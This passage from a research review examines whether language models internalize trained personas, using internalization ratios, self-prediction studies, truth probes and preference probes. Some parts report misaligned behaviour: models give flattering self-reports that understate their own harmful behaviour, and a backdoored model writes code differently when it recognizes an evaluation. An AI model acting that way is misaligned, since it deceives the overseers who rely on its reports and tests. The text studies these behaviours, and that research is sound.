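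In their own method, one copy of the model gets the full profile and guides a second copy, which gets less of it and writes the replies. Training moves the second copy's word choices toward those of the first. The table compares this method with others. Its last column shows how far consistency, scored on a 100-point scale, drops between 10-turn and 60-turn conversations.

| Training method | Internalization ratio | Drop in consistency |
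|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 22.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.74 | Not reported |
| Learning from a larger model's replies | 0.77 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole conversations | 0.78 | 12.0 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.86 | 5.2 |

DPO on pairs of in-character and out-of-character replies raised the ratio only from 0.71 to 0.74. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat training with several seeds, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Methods with higher ratios also lost less consistency in long conversations, so the ratio might predict how well a character lasts. But their own method included training on conversations of up to 40 turns, which alone could explain its small drop in consistency.

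A model with a higher ratio can still play the character worse. A model that scores 48 with the brief profile and 50 with the full one has a ratio of 0.96, while a model that scores 60 and 80 has a ratio of 0.75, although it plays the character better in both conditions. The ratio can also reflect memory more than personality. When Xu and colleagues gave the untrained model brief profiles instead of full ones, its score fell by 28.5 points for knowledge of the character's world but by only 12.8 for personality.

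Even the brief profile specifies which character to play, so the ratio doesn't test whether the model plays that character unprompted. A persona developer could adapt the ratio by dividing the model's score with no system prompt by its score with the whole constitution in the prompt. The developer should report both scores alongside the ratio.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Earlier studies had found only a weak correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and how people perceive their personas, so Maiya and colleagues avoided the simpler method of asking the assistant whether it is candid.

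In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether the models changed their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, where chance would give 50%. Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, at 82%. Prompting models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as far more agreeable but had little or inconsistent effect on how often they gave in to users.

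One could object that a model's self-description might be linked to its behaviour in a regular way that differs from the human pattern. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoid this problem by asking models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model estimates how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of several school subjects, and they compare the estimates with its measured rates. Across nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning, the results were:

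| Who or what the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |

Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models reporting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, higher self-reported scores went with lower scores on behaviour.

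Character training may make self-reports harder to interpret. The introspective stage of Maiya and colleagues' pipeline includes 10,000 self-descriptions, so a model that later describes itself as loving may only be repeating its training data. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

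### Whether the model represents the character's beliefs as true

Testing the actor-like model requires looking inside it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this with characters whose beliefs are now known to be false. They trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

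Their main instrument was a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements, recorded its activations at the end of each, and found the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best separated the two groups. A new statement with activations $h$ then gets the score

$$s(h) = \frac{w\cdot h + b - m_F}{m_T - m_F},$$

where $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the average values of $w \cdot h + b$ for false and true statements. A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If training raised the aether statement from 0.3 to 0.8, the model would have come to represent it much more as it represents true statements.

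Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour. They placed a false claim in the model's previous reply, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona. The second is Maiya and colleagues' character training pipeline. The third is training on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data.

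| | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of false beliefs toward "true" | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| Stood by the claim when challenged | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Reasoned from the claim | 35% | 70% | 82% |

The shifts aren't exactly comparable, because the character training figure is relative to matched statements that the character would have rejected, and the emergent misalignment figure covers statements that deny or praise historical atrocities.

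Persona fine-tuning hardly changed the models' truth scores, even though the persona's system prompt was still present during the tests. The same models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time, and a judge gave their answers to open-ended questions an average of 87 out of 100 for sounding like the character. That rating did not measure how far the models agreed with the character's worldview.

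These models resembled the actor, but imperfectly. When challenged, they stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have accepted. They often took back a false belief while still speaking as the character, so a judge of style alone would have missed these retractions. For example, a model can keep writing in Victorian prose while conceding that the aether does not exist.

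Character training went deeper, but it is hard to say how much. Training can change the direction in activation space that best separates true from false statements, so Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each trained model. The retrained probes gave the shift of 0.20, or 0.12 at an earlier layer, while the original probe gave only 0.04. When they kept the original probe's direction but recalculated the averages for true and false statements, the shift was 0.39. All of these shifts are positive, and the models' behaviour is consistent with them. Character-trained models denied modern facts unknown in the character's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

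The probe may also detect how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. The team trained it on simple facts, whereas many historical errors sound reasonable. They did rule out the possibility that the probe only recognizes what the character would say, because a second probe trained to detect that had a direction almost perpendicular to the first.

### What the model represents as good

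A truth probe reveals little about whether an assistant has internalized a warm and candid character, because that character involves few disputed facts. The developer needs to know whether the model represents an honest review of a bad poem as better than a flattering one.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose between two tasks at a time and used the choices to estimate how much it favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions for Gemma had a correlation of 0.87 with the estimates. When they added the probe's direction to the activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second, the share of trials in which Gemma chose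 the first task went from about 1% to 99% as they varied the strength of the intervention.

When Gemma acted as its ordinary assistant, harmful replies scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones on this probe. When a prompt told it to play an evil persona, harmful replies scored 1.2 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model's representations of the same text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone is unlikely to explain it.

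A prompt can therefore change what a model represents as good, although Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts did little to change what it represents as true. This complicates the fourth meaning, because an actor-like model could represent its role's values as good while it plays the role, and the probe would not distinguish it from a model with no other character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underneath the personas. Their probe can still test defaults. A developer could run it with no system prompt and compare its scores for candid and flattering replies before and after character training.

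There is some direct evidence that DPO changes internal evaluations. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3 8B's activations that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed at its task. They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular target word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The target word had the highest internal value among the options 21% of the time before training, which is about chance, and 36% of the time afterwards. Its value also rose in ordinary sentences that contained the word.

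DPO can thus affect more than the choice it trains. But Jiang and colleagues' direction measures expected success, not moral goodness. After training on preference pairs that favour candour, a model might represent candid replies as likely to succeed without representing honesty as good in any wider sense.

### Whether stable behaviour is enough

Some would argue that the developer doesn't need to look inside the model, because users are affected only by what it writes and does. On Anthropic's account of personas, every assistant is a character that the model simulates, so playing a role doesn't count against a model. Researchers also judge internal measures by how well they predict behaviour, so behaviour is already the standard. Even in Sturgeon and colleagues' study, a challenge and a follow-up question were enough to distinguish the shallow personas from the deeper ones.

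The opposing argument is that nobody can observe whether a model stays in role everywhere. A developer can test perhaps a few thousand conversations, and many different models would behave alike in all of them. If one of those models also represents the character's beliefs and values as its own, it may be more likely to act on them in an unfamiliar situation. The historical personas fit this argument because they sounded almost perfect in ordinary questioning, but their low truth scores were a sign that they might drop the role under a different kind of test.

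A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Jiang and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to write code in one style during evaluations and another in normal use. Before the model wrote anything, its internal value was clearly higher for evaluation prompts than for normal ones. The original model did not have this difference. Behavioural tests that the trained model recognized as evaluations would have shown only the first style.

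So far, however, internal measures predict behaviour only weakly. Among the personas that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned, a statement's truth score correlated at 0.21 with whether the model stood by it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The models stood by about 7% of statements with a score one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. In models with emergent misalignment, truth scores had no such relationship with whether the model reasoned from a claim, which was the closest equivalent test. Character-trained models stood by their false beliefs at least as often as misaligned ones, even though their truth scores had shifted less.

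These correlations don't settle the disagreement, because they don't show whether an internal measure adds anything to ordinary testing. To find out, researchers could train many personas, score their behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar conversations, and fit

$$\text{unfamiliar score} = a + b\,(\text{familiar score}) + c\,(\text{internal measure}).$$

If $c$ were clearly positive, then among models that behave equally well in familiar conversations, those with the stronger internal change would do better in unfamiliar ones. If $c$ were close to zero, the probe would add nothing to what the developer could learn from behaviour. None of the studies described here ran this comparison. Until someone does, a developer who can write another hundred unfamiliar conversations will probably learn more from them than from a probe. Probes are more useful in situations that are hard to stage, such as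 work that lasts for days, or in which the model may recognize that it is being tested.
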